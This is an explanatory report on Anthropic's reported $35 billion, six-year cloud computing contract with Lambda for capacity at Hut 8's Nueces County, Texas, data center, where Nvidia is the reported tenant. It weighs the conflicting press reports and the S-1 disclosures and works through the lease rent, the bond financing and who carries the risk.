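# Anthropic's $35 billion cloud computing agreement with Lambda

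## The agreement and the four companies behind it

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, has reportedly agreed to buy $35 billion of cloud computing from Lambda, a California company that rents out AI chips. The Wall Street Journal first reported the agreement on 31 August 2026, citing people familiar with it. The agreement runs for six years and covers about 350 megawatts of capacity in Nueces County, on the Texas Gulf Coast around Corpus Christi, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic’s $35B Lambda Deal Connects Nvidia to Hut 8*.

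Hut 8, a company that started out in bitcoin mining, is building the data center and reportedly leasing it to Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips. Lambda will pay Nvidia for access to the building, install and run chips that it buys from Nvidia, and sell the resulting computing to Anthropic. The price of that access is unknown, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*.

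### Why the contract counts megawatts

The chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. This suits AI models, whose work consists almost entirely of such calculations. Data center companies usually measure contracts for GPU time by electric power rather than by the number of GPUs, because power is the first limit a site reaches.

An operator can replace the chips every few years, but enlarging the grid connection is much harder. The cooling has to grow with it, since nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. A cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs draws more than 100 kilowatts, so one megawatt supports fewer than ten cabinets, however much floor space is free. Gaetano Crupi, whose firm USIT invested in Lambda, said in a Lambda statement (2025) that the most valuable infrastructure will be whatever "converts kilowatts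 into tokens with minimal friction". Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

Megawatts are an imperfect measure of computing capacity because each generation of chips does more computation per watt. 350 megawatts of new chips therefore provide much more computing than the same wattage of old ones.

There are also two ways to count a site's megawatts. IT capacity is the power available to the computers. Utility capacity is the power the grid connection can deliver to the whole site, including cooling equipment and the electricity lost in transformers and cables. The Energy Mag reports that Hut 8's Texas campus, Beacon Point, has 704 megawatts of IT capacity and one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of utility capacity. Calling it a one-gigawatt data center therefore overstates the power available to its computers by about 40%. The 350 megawatts in the Anthropic agreement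 are probably IT capacity, because the figure nearly matches the 352 megawatts of IT capacity in each of the campus's two phases.

### Hut 8, the builder

Hut 8 began as a Canadian bitcoin miner in 2017. Miners run specialised computers that guess trillions of numbers a second, and whoever finds one that satisfies a rule in the bitcoin software receives new bitcoin. Anyone can buy the same machines, so profit depends heavily on the price of electricity. Miners therefore spent years looking for large supplies of cheap electricity. They bought or leased land near substations and power plants and signed agreements with utilities for tens or hundreds of megawatts.

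AI companies now also want large grid connections and struggle to get them. A utility that receives a request for several hundred megawatts has to study the effect on the grid, and often has to build new lines or substations before it can approve the request. That can take years, so a company that already has land and a grid connection can offer AI companies a shorter wait.

Leasing data centers gives bitcoin miners a steadier income than mining. The bitcoin software halves the mining reward roughly every four years, most recently in April 2024, and the price of bitcoin swings widely, whereas a data center tenant commits to a decade or more of rent. In 2025, Hut 8 moved nearly all its mining machines into a majority-owned subsidiary, American Bitcoin. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026), a Reuters story, describes Hut 8 as "crypto-mining-turned-AI".

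The mining machines are useless for AI because their chips can do only the one calculation that bitcoin requires. The sheds that house them are little more useful, because an AI data center needs denser cooling, backup power and fast data links. Hut 8 brings from its mining business mainly the skill of finding and securing power, and it has to put up new buildings to use that skill for AI.

Hut 8 has signed tenants for 949 megawatts of IT capacity at two campuses, neither of which was due to deliver any before 2027. Beacon Point accounts for 704 megawatts and River Bend, in Louisiana, for the other 245. The tenant at River Bend is Fluidstack, another company that rents out AI computing, and Anthropic is also a partner there. Fluidstack's 15-year lease is worth $7 billion. Google has provided a backstop for it, which means that if Fluidstack failed to pay, Hut 8 and its lenders could turn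 to Google for the payments it has guaranteed.

Backstops can also cover unsold computing. Meta is contractually required to buy any GPU capacity that Nebius, a cloud company in Amsterdam, fails to sell to others. That lets Nebius borrow on the strength of Meta's credit, as a Nebius executive explained in a panel write-up that The Information ran as partner content.

### Nvidia, the tenant

Nvidia usually just sells chips to data centers, but at Beacon Point it reportedly also holds the 15-year lease. Hut 8 has described its tenant only as an investment-grade technology company, meaning one that credit rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Nvidia has also invested in Lambda and Anthropic, the two companies that handle its chips under the agreement.

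Large data center leases are commonly triple-net, meaning the tenant pays the property taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent. If the rent is $100 million a year and those three costs come to $15 million, the tenant pays $115 million. Under an all-in lease at the same rent, the landlord would cover the $15 million out of its $100 million. Triple-net rent in a landlord's announcement is therefore much closer to profit than the same rent under an all-in lease.

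### Lambda, the cloud provider

Lambda is a neocloud, a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Other neoclouds include CoreWeave, Nebius and the London company Nscale. The older cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are known as hyperscalers and sell many kinds of computing to a wide range of customers. According to Dina (2026), in *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO*, neoclouds compete with hyperscalers on price and with one another on chip availability.

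The twin brothers Stephen and Michael Balaban, computer science graduates of the University of Michigan, founded Lambda in 2012. For years, a large part of its business was selling researchers workstations and servers with GPUs already installed. *No side quests for Lambda* (Asplund, 2026) reports that those sales were about $100 million a year as of 2024 and that the buyers included 97% of the top US research universities. Lambda closed that business in August 2025 because GPUs had become so scarce that renting them by the hour paid better than selling them. A month later, it withdrew its chat assistant and a service that ran ready-made models for developers, which freed chips for long contracts with large customers.

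Lambda now sells access to clusters, which are groups of GPUs wired together to work on one job. A customer can order a cluster of up to 165,000 GPUs and choose settings such as the firewall and the handling of encryption keys, according to *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 after inking $35B cloud deal with Lambda* (Deutscher, 2026). Nvidia supplies all the chips and server racks. Lambda's public cloud has more than 10,000 customers, who bring in roughly a third of the company's revenue, its finance chief Charles Fisher told the panel in The Information.

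A few very large buyers, including Nvidia and Microsoft, matter far more. Nvidia signed a four-year, $1.5 billion contract to have Lambda host 18,000 GPUs for Nvidia's own researchers. Weinberg, Holmes and colleagues reported in *Nvidia-Backed Cloud Provider Lambda in Talks to Raise $350 Million* that Nvidia had recently been Lambda's biggest customer. On 3 November 2025, Lambda (2025) announced a multi-year, "multibillion-dollar" agreement to deploy tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs for Microsoft, but did not give an exact value.

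Lambda has paid for its growth partly by selling shares. In February 2025 it raised $480 million from investors including Nvidia, which had not backed the company before. Lambda said the round brought its total equity funding to $863 million. SiliconANGLE's *AI infrastructure startup Lambda closes $480M investment* (2025) gave a reported valuation of $2.5 billion. Two weeks after the Microsoft announcement, Lambda raised more than $1.5 billion in a round led by TWG Global, the holding company of investors Thomas Tull and Mark Walter. Asplund puts the valuation at $5.9 billion.

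Lambda has also borrowed, increasingly against particular customers' contracts. A customer with strong credit commits to renting a batch of GPUs, lenders advance the money to buy them, and the customer's payments repay the loan. In August 2026 Lambda took out a $926 million loan of this type for servers dedicated to one investment-grade customer, according to its law firm, Davis Polk, in *Lambda $926 million senior secured term loan B facility*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* that the customer was Nvidia, and gives the sum as $917 million. Two weeks later Lambda borrowed about $1 billion more for chips that Microsoft will lease. Stanciuc points out that the lenders are relying less on Lambda's own revenue than on Microsoft's willingness to keep paying.

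In May 2026 Lambda had replaced Stephen Balaban as chief executive with Michel Combes, a former head of the phone company Sprint. Balaban became chief technology officer. Lambda (2026) said at the time that the new team's goal was to reach three gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. The Texas capacity would be a little over a tenth of that. By late August the company was in talks to raise up to $3 billion at a valuation of $12 billion or more. By early October, with the Anthropic contract signed, it was raising as much as $4 billion at a valuation of $14.5 billion before the new money. The investment firms Blackstone and Coatue were leading the round, and management aimed to list the company on the stock market in 2027. Those figures come from the Chinese finance portal 东方财富网, in *AI算力订单暴增至500亿美元！英伟达支持的Lambda拟融资40亿美元冲刺IPO* (2026).

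The same article shows how much Lambda now depends on one customer. Its backlog, the value of computing that customers have ordered but Lambda has not yet delivered, rose from $15 billion in June 2026 to $50 billion in September. Anthropic's $35 billion equals the entire increase and 70% of the new total.

Spread evenly over six years, the contract would bring in about $5.8 billion a year. Lambda expected revenue of just over $1.5 billion for 2026, according to another Chinese finance site, 金融界, in *AI算力资本战再升级!英伟达系“新云”Lambda拟融资30亿美元 为算力版图与IPO装填“弹药* (2026). Lambda has run large clusters before, but it has now promised one customer nearly four times as much computing a year, by value, as it expected to sell to all its customers in 2026.

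### Anthropic, the customer

Anthropic needs GPUs both to train its models and to run the finished models for customers, which the industry calls inference. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts its training material well. The developer bears that cost even if no one ever uses the model. The cost of inference rises with use, because every request requires new computation. The developer can spread inference over many sites, while training works best on chips close together.

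In February 2025, Lambda roughly estimated that training Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model, took about $120 million of computing and that answering one request cost around three cents. Lambda argued that using a hundred times more computing is affordable for an answer, at three dollars, but not for training, at $12 billion. At three cents each, however, four billion requests cost as much as the training run, and a popular chatbot handles that many quickly. The Energy Mag describes the Texas purchase only as computing capacity, which Anthropic could use for training or for answering requests.

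Contracts of this size are often take-or-pay, so the buyer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. Cloud providers want this arrangement because they must repay their loans even when the chips are idle, and because chips lose value fast. An estimate in The Information has GPUs depreciating over about six years, the length of the Anthropic agreement, though a CoreWeave executive on the same panel argued that older chips keep earning money well beyond that.

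The $35 billion is committed spend, money that a company has contracted to pay in future years but has not yet paid. If a company signs a six-year contract at $100 million a year and pays for the first year, it has spent $100 million and still has $500 million committed. Customers in such deals generally start paying when the provider delivers working machines, although some pay a deposit earlier. The building in Nueces County was still under construction in August 2026.

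## Checking what was agreed: the reports and where they disagree

None of the four companies announced the agreement when the news broke, so its terms first came from journalists' anonymous sources. The companies have added little since, and the main exception appears to be Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. An analyst who discussed that filing puts the contract at $34.9 billion and says Anthropic now has the right to cancel it.

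### The first reports

The Wall Street Journal published first, on 31 August 2026, citing more than one person familiar with the deal. Reuters and Bloomberg followed the same day with one unnamed source each. AFP's story came out on 1 September in outlets including eNCA (*Anthropic signs $35B computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*, 2026). AFP had its own source for the six-year term and relied on the Journal for Nvidia's role.

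The details of Nvidia's lease and Lambda's payments to Nvidia come from the Journal. Reuters, in the story that CNA carried, had its own source for the price, the seller and the county. Bloomberg reported the figure of about 350 megawatts, according to a Quartz article that Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026) quotes.

The same person may have spoken to several of the four news organisations, so there may be fewer than four sources. The news organisations also did not reveal which company the sources work for. Lambda was trying to raise money from investors at the time, so someone on its side would have had a reason to publicise a large contract. That is a reason to want Anthropic to confirm the price, though it is not evidence that the price is wrong.

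Most other articles repeat these four. Turner's *Anthropic Strikes $35bn Lambda Compute Deal* and 金融界's *Anthropic再签350亿美元算力大单* (2026) both cite one unnamed person and list the same earlier Anthropic contracts in the same order. Quartz credits that list to Bloomberg, so both articles probably follow Bloomberg too. Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Signs USD 35 Bn Computing Deal with Nvidia* (2026) names the wrong seller in its headline, but the article itself correctly names Lambda.

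### What the companies have confirmed

Anthropic declined to comment on the first reports, and Nvidia, Lambda and Hut 8 did not immediately respond, according to Turner. w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* (2026) noted that none of them had commented publicly by 2 September.

Hut 8 has confirmed that it is building a data center in Nueces County but has not named the tenant. In July it announced that the first-phase tenant, which it called a "high-investment-grade company", had also leased the second phase. The summary of third-quarter results that Hut 8 (2026) published on 4 November mentions "contracted projects" moving toward delivery but doesn't name the tenant either.

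Anthropic was less free to stay silent because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that does so in the US must first file an S-1, which sets out its finances, risks and large obligations. Investors can sue over false statements or important omissions in an S-1, which makes it much stronger evidence of a contract than an anonymous source. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Anthropic amended it on 2 November, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, two days before the shares began trading.

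The amendment of 2 November put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this total includes contracts signed after 30 September. It should include the Lambda contract, which would make up about 4% of the total.

In a Substack note on 19 November, the analyst Nick Patience gave the total from the amended filing, then wrote that Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda because Lambda had missed a lease deadline. He does not quote the filing on this point, but it is probably his source, because his figure is more exact than any in the first press reports and outsiders rarely learn of a missed contractual deadline unless one of the parties discloses it. His figure rounds to the Journal's $35 billion,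 and Lambda's reported backlog of orders also grew by $35 billion between June and September. The contract almost certainly exists, at the price the Journal gave.

The right to cancel is the more important news. Such clauses protect a buyer when a supplier sells computing before it has a building for the chips. The supplier promises to secure the building by a certain date, and if it fails, the buyer can usually cancel without paying for the remaining years. The buyer can also stay and use the threat of cancelling to ask for a lower price or a firmer delivery date.

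About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either give Anthropic termination rights or start only if conditions in the contracts are met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). The Lambda contract is probably in that group and, if so, makes up about a sixth of it.

Patience's wording implies that Anthropic had not cancelled the contract by 19 November. Anthropic had a financial reason to keep it. The company spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, and in a passage of its filing that Rijo quotes, it describes this computing as costing "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. A cancellation would eliminate most of Lambda's backlog.

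### Who holds the lease

Most reports identify Nvidia as the tenant. AFP, Turner and the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 美 데이터센터 47조원 계약…700㎿ 확보*, all take this from the Wall Street Journal, so they don't independently confirm it. The Financial Times also names Nvidia.

The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026) instead reports that Lambda holds the lease and that Nvidia has a separate arrangement with Hut 8 to secure the capacity. The article cites the Journal and Reuters for the deal and no source of its own. But according to the Quartz article, the Journal reported that Lambda won the contract "without having to independently source or lease" the space, so The Next Web probably misread the Journal.

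Hut 8's own description of its tenant as "high-investment-grade" is better evidence, because it does not depend on the Journal. Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, easily fits that description, but Lambda does not. Lambda has had to borrow against the credit of customers such as Microsoft, which a company with a high credit rating of its own would have little need to do. Hut 8 has not confirmed that the tenant is Nvidia, but its description makes Lambda very unlikely.

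However, the lease deadline in Patience's note implies that Lambda needed a lease too. The two accounts are consistent if Nvidia was to rent the building from Hut 8 and sublet all or part of it to Lambda, whose payments to Nvidia would be the rent. 정 also describes the arrangement as a form of subletting. In that case, Lambda had not yet signed its sublease when The Next Web described it as the leaseholder, and it then failed to sign in time. But Patience does not identify the building or the landlord, so the missed deadline could concern a different lease.

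### Capacity and length

정 gives the capacity as 700 megawatts, twice Bloomberg's figure. The 700 megawatts is probably the IT capacity of the whole campus, both phases of which Nvidia reportedly leases. A reader of the Journal's story could easily mistake everything Nvidia leases for what Anthropic is buying.

The price supports Bloomberg's figure of 350 megawatts. Over six years, $35 billion comes to about $16.7 million per megawatt per year at 350 megawatts, or $8.3 million at 700. Anthropic's contract with Nscale works out at $16.3 million, using the 460 megawatts and $45 billion that 정 reports and the six-year term that AFP reports. If 700 megawatts were right, Lambda would be charging Anthropic about half of Nscale's price for a deal made in the same month. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, also puts both deals at about $16 million per megawatt per year.

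The best available figure for the length of the contract is six years, although it has fewer sources than the price does. AFP's anonymous source gave that figure, Entrepreneur India has the same one, and nobody has reported a different length. The Next Web wrote that "no term was disclosed", which is compatible with six years because neither Anthropic nor Lambda had announced anything.

### The $45 billion figure

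According to another version in circulation, Anthropic secured six years of computing for about $45 billion ahead of its IPO (its first sale of shares to the public). That is about $10 billion more than the price in every report above.

It does match the Nscale contract. In late August, reports emerged that Anthropic would pay Nscale $45 billion over six years for computing in West Virginia. The two contracts are easy to confuse because both sellers are neoclouds in which Nvidia has invested, both deals reportedly run for six years, and the Lambda news came about a week later. Articles about Lambda also tend to mention Nscale within a few lines. In AFP's story, for example, a photo caption directly under the headline about Lambda describes the "six-year-long deal worth $45 billion" with Nscale.

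Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, is a weaker candidate. 金融界 and Turner both put it at $45 billion, but neither gives it a six-year term. In October, DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* covered a report that the two companies were discussing another contract of the same size, which adds to the confusion.

The price per megawatt is one way to check the $45 billion figure. If Lambda were charging that much for 350 megawatts over six years, Anthropic would be paying $21.4 million per megawatt per year, about 30% more than it pays Nscale. Such a premium is possible, since sites and delivery dates differ, but no report mentions one.

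Patience's note is stronger evidence. It lists the Lambda contract at $34.9 billion and, separately, up to $44.6 billion with Nscale that depends on financing not yet in place. These amounts round to the $35 billion and $45 billion in the original press reports, so a mix-up with Nscale is by far the most likely origin of the $45 billion figure.

The part about the IPO gets the timing right, because Anthropic signed both contracts before it listed. It was also reasonable to connect the Lambda deal with the listing, and *Anthropic Just Committed $35 Billion to Compute* (Ehsan, 2026) did so with the correct price of $35 billion. It presented the deal as an obligation Anthropic had taken on against money it had not yet raised, and cited an analyst who saw an IPO as the only way out.

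But "locked in" is too strong. If Patience is right, Anthropic went public with the right to leave the Lambda contract, and part or all of the Nscale contract still depended on financing. Neither supplier had fully secured what it had promised to sell.

### Known and unknown terms

Several terms that affect the deal's cost and risk remain unclear, including the generation of chips. The reports agree that Lambda will install Nvidia hardware. 22V Research treats the deal as a purchase of capacity on Vera Rubin, the generation after Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This is plausible for a building that will not open before 2027, but it is an analyst's interpretation that none of the companies has confirmed.

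The payment schedule is also unknown. According to AdValorem, Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion under all its contracts in the 12 months from 30 September 2026, but it is unclear how much of that, if any, would go to Lambda. Most of the payments to Lambda probably fall later, unless the contract requires a deposit.

The contract may well be take-or-pay, because companies generally report a purchase commitment when a contract obliges them to pay at least a minimum amount. Even a strict take-or-pay clause would normally apply only to computing that Lambda has made available, so it would not oblige Anthropic to pay for a data center that Lambda failed to lease.

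| Term | Best available version | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller | Anthropic buys from Lambda | Wall Street Journal, Reuters, Patience | Reported; the S-1 probably confirms it |
| Price | $34.9 billion | Patience | Reported; the S-1 probably confirms it |
| Length | Six years | AFP, in eNCA | Reported |
| Capacity | About 350 megawatts | Bloomberg, via Slashdot | Reported |
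| Site | Hut 8's campus in Nueces County | w.media | Campus confirmed; link to Anthropic reported |
| Tenant of Hut 8 | Nvidia, for 15 years | Entrepreneur India | Reported |
| Lambda's payments to Nvidia | No figure | None | Unknown |
| Exit rights | Anthropic may cancel because Lambda missed a lease deadline | Patience | Reported; other exit rights unknown |
| Chip generation | Possibly Vera Rubin | 22V Research | Unknown |
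| Payment schedule | No figures | None | Unknown |
| Take-or-pay | Likely | None | Unknown |

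## Reading the 15-year lease on the Texas data center

Hut 8's lease is the best-documented contract in the arrangement because Hut 8, as a listed company, has published the lease's size, price and length, as well as the terms of the debt that pays for the building. The Beacon Point campus has two leases, one for each phase, though most reports describe them as one.

### A bitcoin site turned over to AI

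Beacon Point covers about 521 acres near Calallen, a neighbourhood of Corpus Christi. Hut 8 originally chose the site for American Bitcoin, its mining subsidiary, because it expected to get power there quickly. In 2025, according to Blockspace's *Hut 8 Q3 earnings*, Hut 8 was developing an unnamed one-gigawatt site in Texas, which was probably Beacon Point.

Hut 8 redirected the site to AI companies when their demand for power grew. Hut 8 (2026) presents this in its announcement of the first lease as a deliberate strategy of securing power first and keeping the choice of customer open. Hut 8's agreement with the utility AEP Texas for the site's 1,000-megawatt grid connection covers delivery over AEP's lines. The electricity itself normally comes from a separate seller in that part of Texas.

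Hut 8 also redesigned the first building. It had planned for 224 megawatts of IT capacity, based on the chips then in use, but switched to DSX, Nvidia's blueprint for very large AI data centers, in which each rack (a cabinet of servers) draws far more power. The new design fits 352 megawatts, 57% more, on the same land and with the same grid connection. If the building's share of that connection was about 500 megawatts all along, the first design would have delivered only 45% of it to computers, compared with 70% now. The older racks would apparently have filled the building before using all its power.

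The redesign increased the total rent Hut 8 could charge. At the same rent per megawatt, a 224-megawatt building would have earned about $6.2 billion over 15 years instead of $9.8 billion. However, a denser building also needs more power and cooling equipment.

The redesigned building will have six data halls. Jacobs, an engineering company, is managing the construction. King & Spalding, a law firm that worked for Hut 8, describes the agreement under which Jacobs is doing this as a multi-billion-dollar one. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, is also working on the project. By August 2026, Hut 8 had started building the first phase and the campus substation.

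*Calallen residents worry proposed Hut 8 AI data center will bring noise* (Molina, 2026) reported that the data center could stand just feet from homes and that residents were worried about noise, water and strain on the power grid. The area was in a Stage 3 drought at the time. According to *Beacon Point AI* (Hofmann, 2026), Hut 8 promised to use no municipal water. It plans a closed cooling loop, which recirculates liquid between the computers and the coolers instead of letting it evaporate. This addresses the concern about water, but such systems usually rely on large fans, so the concern about noise remains.

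### The two leases and their rent

Hut 8 announced the first lease on 6 May 2026 and the second on 20 July. Each covers 352 megawatts of IT capacity for 15 years and is worth $9.8 billion in total rent. The leases are triple-net, the rent rises 3% a year, and the tenant can renew each lease three times, for five years each time. Hut 8 (2026) says the second lease has the same tenant and "substantially the same terms" as the first. Together, the leases cover the whole campus and are worth $19.6 billion in rent before any renewals.

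Hut 8 also expects $9.8 billion of net operating income from each lease. It defines this as rent minus any running costs that the tenant does not reimburse. The figure matches the rent because the tenant in a triple-net lease covers practically all the running costs. Profit would be lower, because net operating income does not deduct Hut 8's overheads, the building's depreciation or the interest on the debt.

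The net operating income averages $655 million a year per lease, but the tenant pays less than that at first and more later. The total and the growth rate are enough to work out the rent for each year. If the first year's rent is R, the second year's is 1.03 × R, the third year's is 1.03² × R, and so on up to 1.03¹⁴ × R in year 15. These 15 payments add up to:

R × (1.03¹⁵ − 1) / 0.03 = 18.6 × R

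Since the total is $9.8 billion, the first-year rent, R, is about $527 million. The rent doesn't pass the $655 million annual average until the ninth year, and it reaches about $797 million by year 15.

Landlords usually quote data center rents per kilowatt per month. Dividing $527 million by 352,000 kilowatts and 12 months gives a rent of about $125, which rises to $189 by year 15. The rent covers the building and its power and cooling equipment, but not the chips. The tenant normally pays for electricity separately.

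Averaged over 15 years, the rent is about $155 per kilowatt per month at Beacon Point and $159 at River Bend, Hut 8's Louisiana campus. The Beacon Point tenant therefore seems to have received little or no discount for leasing a much larger site.

The $9.8 billion figure assumes that the whole building starts earning rent at once, but Hut 8 will probably hand over the six halls in stages, so it may collect less in the first year. Rent due in the 2040s is also worth less than rent due now. Discounted at 6.129% a year, the interest rate on the first building's debt, the 15 years of rent are worth about $6.1 billion at the start of the lease.

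### Why $50.2 billion is only a ceiling

Some headlines valued the leases at $50 billion. Hut 8's figure is $50.2 billion, but that includes 15 years of rent that the tenant has not agreed to pay. Extending the same formula from 15 years to 30 gives about $25.1 billion per lease, which matches Hut 8's figure for a lease with all three renewals. So Hut 8 seems to assume that the rent would keep rising 3% a year during the renewals instead of resetting to the market price.

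| Period of one lease | Annual rent, first to last year | Total rent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–15 | $527 million to $797 million | $9.80 billion | Contracted |
| Years 16–20 | $821 million to $924 million | $4.36 billion | First renewal option |
| Years 21–25 | $952 million to $1.07 billion | $5.05 billion | Second renewal option |
| Years 26–30 | $1.10 billion to $1.24 billion | $5.86 billion | Third renewal option |

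About 61% of the $50.2 billion comes from the renewals. Only the tenant can decide to renew, so a price fixed in advance mostly benefits the tenant, although The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease for the first phase* (2026) argues that the options lock in terms Hut 8 already finds attractive.

In year 16 the rent would be about $194 per kilowatt per month. If similar buildings rent for more than that, the tenant can renew and pay less than the market price. If they rent for less, it can leave or demand a lower rent, and Hut 8 may have to find a new tenant for a 15-year-old data center. Hut 8 would collect the full $50.2 billion only if the tenant used all six renewal options, three on each lease.

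The $19.6 billion is much firmer, but Hut 8 still has to finish both buildings, because a tenant normally owes rent only after the landlord hands over the space. The rent doesn't depend on Anthropic, whose six-year agreement with Lambda covers less than half of the 15 years. The Energy Mag warns against adding the leases to the $35 billion as a single revenue stream. Doing so would probably count some money twice, because Lambda is likely to use part of Anthropic's payments to pay Nvidia.

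### How Nvidia's name came out

Hut 8 declined to name the tenant when it announced the first lease, according to Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). It later gave some clues to the tenant's identity. When it closed the financing in June, Hut 8 (2026) said "high-investment-grade" meant a credit rating of AA− or higher, which few technology companies have. In July it cited the switch to Nvidia's DSX blueprint as an example of designing the campus around the tenant's needs.

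These clues fit Nvidia, but also other large companies that buy its chips. Milbank (2026), a law firm that worked on the financing, described the tenant as "hyperscale", which fits the big cloud companies better than Nvidia.

On 28 July the Financial Times identified the tenant as Nvidia, citing five people familiar with the deal. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. An Nvidia spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the lease, replying that the company was working with partners to speed up the building of AI data centers through DSX (Rajan and Mukherjee, 2026, *Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports*). Hut 8 did not respond. Nvidia's reply is weak evidence either way, because large companies often avoid commenting on confidential contracts.

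The Financial Times also reported that Nvidia could sublease the campus to neoclouds that buy its GPUs. The Wall Street Journal's report on Lambda, published nearly five weeks later, makes this more credible, although the two newspapers may have shared some sources.

Hut 8 would normally want to advertise such a strong tenant. The Next Web's *Nvidia is the mystery tenant behind Hut 8’s $50bn Texas data centre* suggests that the contract bars Hut 8 from naming the tenant. This is plausible, since Hut 8 listed the tenant as "confidential" in its May announcement.

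### Borrowing against the rent

Hut 8's existing business is far too small to pay for the campus. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, lists revenue of $146 million and a net loss of $430 million for the first half of 2026. The loss was mainly due to a fall in the value of its bitcoin. Hut 8 borrowed against the lease to pay for the first building.

On 9 June a Hut 8 subsidiary, Beacon Point DC, sold $4.25 billion of notes, a type of bond, at 6.129% interest. The subsidiary will use the rent from the first building to pay interest and repay the notes by 30 November 2042. If it defaults, the noteholders have first claim on nearly all its assets, but the notes are "non-recourse", meaning the noteholders cannot demand the money from Hut 8 itself.

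The tenant does not guarantee the notes either. It owes rent to the subsidiary, so its strong credit helps the noteholders only once that rent is due. This probably explains much of why Moody's rated the notes at least five steps below the tenant's rating, at Baa2, which is equivalent to BBB on the other agencies' scale.

The quarterly report confirms that the Beacon Point bonds are rated Baa2, the second-lowest investment-grade rating. Milbank's announcement describes Hut 8's two bond sales, for River Bend and Beacon Point, as both "high yield" and "investment-grade". High yield usually means a rating below investment grade, so that label is wrong for Beacon Point.

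Hut 8 reported far more investor demand for the Beacon Point notes than it could meet. It paid 1.65 percentage points more than the US government pays to borrow, a premium 0.2 points smaller than on the River Bend notes in April. At the end of June, Hut 8 estimated the market value of the Beacon Point notes at $4.30 billion, slightly more than it had borrowed.

The interest is about $260 million a year, roughly half of the first year's rent. The first payment was due on 30 November 2026 and the second is due in May 2027, but neither a data hall nor any rent is expected before the third quarter of 2027. The two payments total about $254 million. Hut 8 put some of the borrowed money into a reserve for debt payments, which can cover interest during construction.

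Repayment of the $4.25 billion principal starts in May 2030. The quarterly report's combined schedule for Hut 8's debts shows repayments rising from $101 million in 2029 to $238 million in 2030. The River Bend notes account for all of the 2029 figure, so Beacon Point probably accounts for most of the $137 million increase. With interest, the subsidiary would owe its noteholders up to about $400 million in 2030. If the building opens on time, its rent that year should be around $560 million. A long construction delay is therefore a bigger danger to the noteholders than a small shortfall in rent.

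The final repayment comes at about the time the first 15-year term should end, so the noteholders can get all their money back without a renewal. If the tenant does renew, Hut 8 can keep the rent without making payments on these notes.

The notes also give a rough idea of the building's cost. Hut 8 described the project as fully funded without needing to sell new shares. Dividing $4.25 billion by 352 megawatts gives about $12 million per megawatt, including fees and reserves but not the chips.

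When Hut 8 filed its quarterly report in August, it was still seeking such financing for the second phase, but had started preparing the site and had bought equipment with long delivery times. If the second building costs about as much as the first, it will need roughly another $4 billion. In November Hut 8 reported an increase in its committed funding, which may include money for this phase.

Anthropic's 350 megawatts would fit in either building, and the reports do not establish which one Lambda will use. If Lambda uses the second, the computing Anthropic has ordered depends on a building that Hut 8 had not yet financed when the Lambda agreement became public.

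## Tracing Nvidia's role and who carries the risk

Anthropic is the only company in the arrangement buying computing for its own use, so its payments have to cover everyone else's costs. If it stopped paying, the other companies would still owe one another what they had promised. Nvidia, for example, would still owe Hut 8 rent on a building that might have no customer.

### The chain of payments

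The table follows the money on the assumption that Anthropic's computing comes from the first of the two Beacon Point buildings.

| Payer | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lambda | Computing | $34.9 billion over six years |
| Lambda | Nvidia | Chips and servers | Unknown, perhaps $12 billion to $16 billion |
| Lambda | Nvidia | Use of the building | Unknown |
| Nvidia | Hut 8's subsidiary | Rent | $9.8 billion over 15 years |
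| Hut 8's subsidiary | Noteholders | Repayment and interest | $4.25 billion by 2042, plus 6.129% annual interest |

The estimate for the chips is based on another project, PORTS-Pike, an Ohio campus that OpenAI will use. Each generation of equipment there could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. If that refers to the campus's first 4.25 gigawatts, 350 megawatts of similar equipment would cost $12 billion to $16 billion. Lambda will probably borrow much of that money, as it did for the servers it runs for Microsoft, and its lenders will then depend on Anthropic's payments too.

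The rent Nvidia pays for the building is a reasonable first guess at what Lambda will pay for it. That rent comes to about $3.4 billion over the first six years, about a tenth of what Anthropic will pay Lambda. Nvidia could charge Lambda more, as a fee for the use of its credit, or less, to help sell its chips. A 20% markup would cost Lambda about 2% of its revenue from the contract, so the price of the chips matters much more to Lambda's profit.

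### Nvidia's five positions

Nvidia has five interests in the deal. It is the building's tenant, supplies the chips and created DSX, the blueprint for the building. It also owns shares in Lambda, and in November 2025 it announced an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic was to adopt an initial gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026*. It is unclear whether the Texas computing counts toward that gigawatt.

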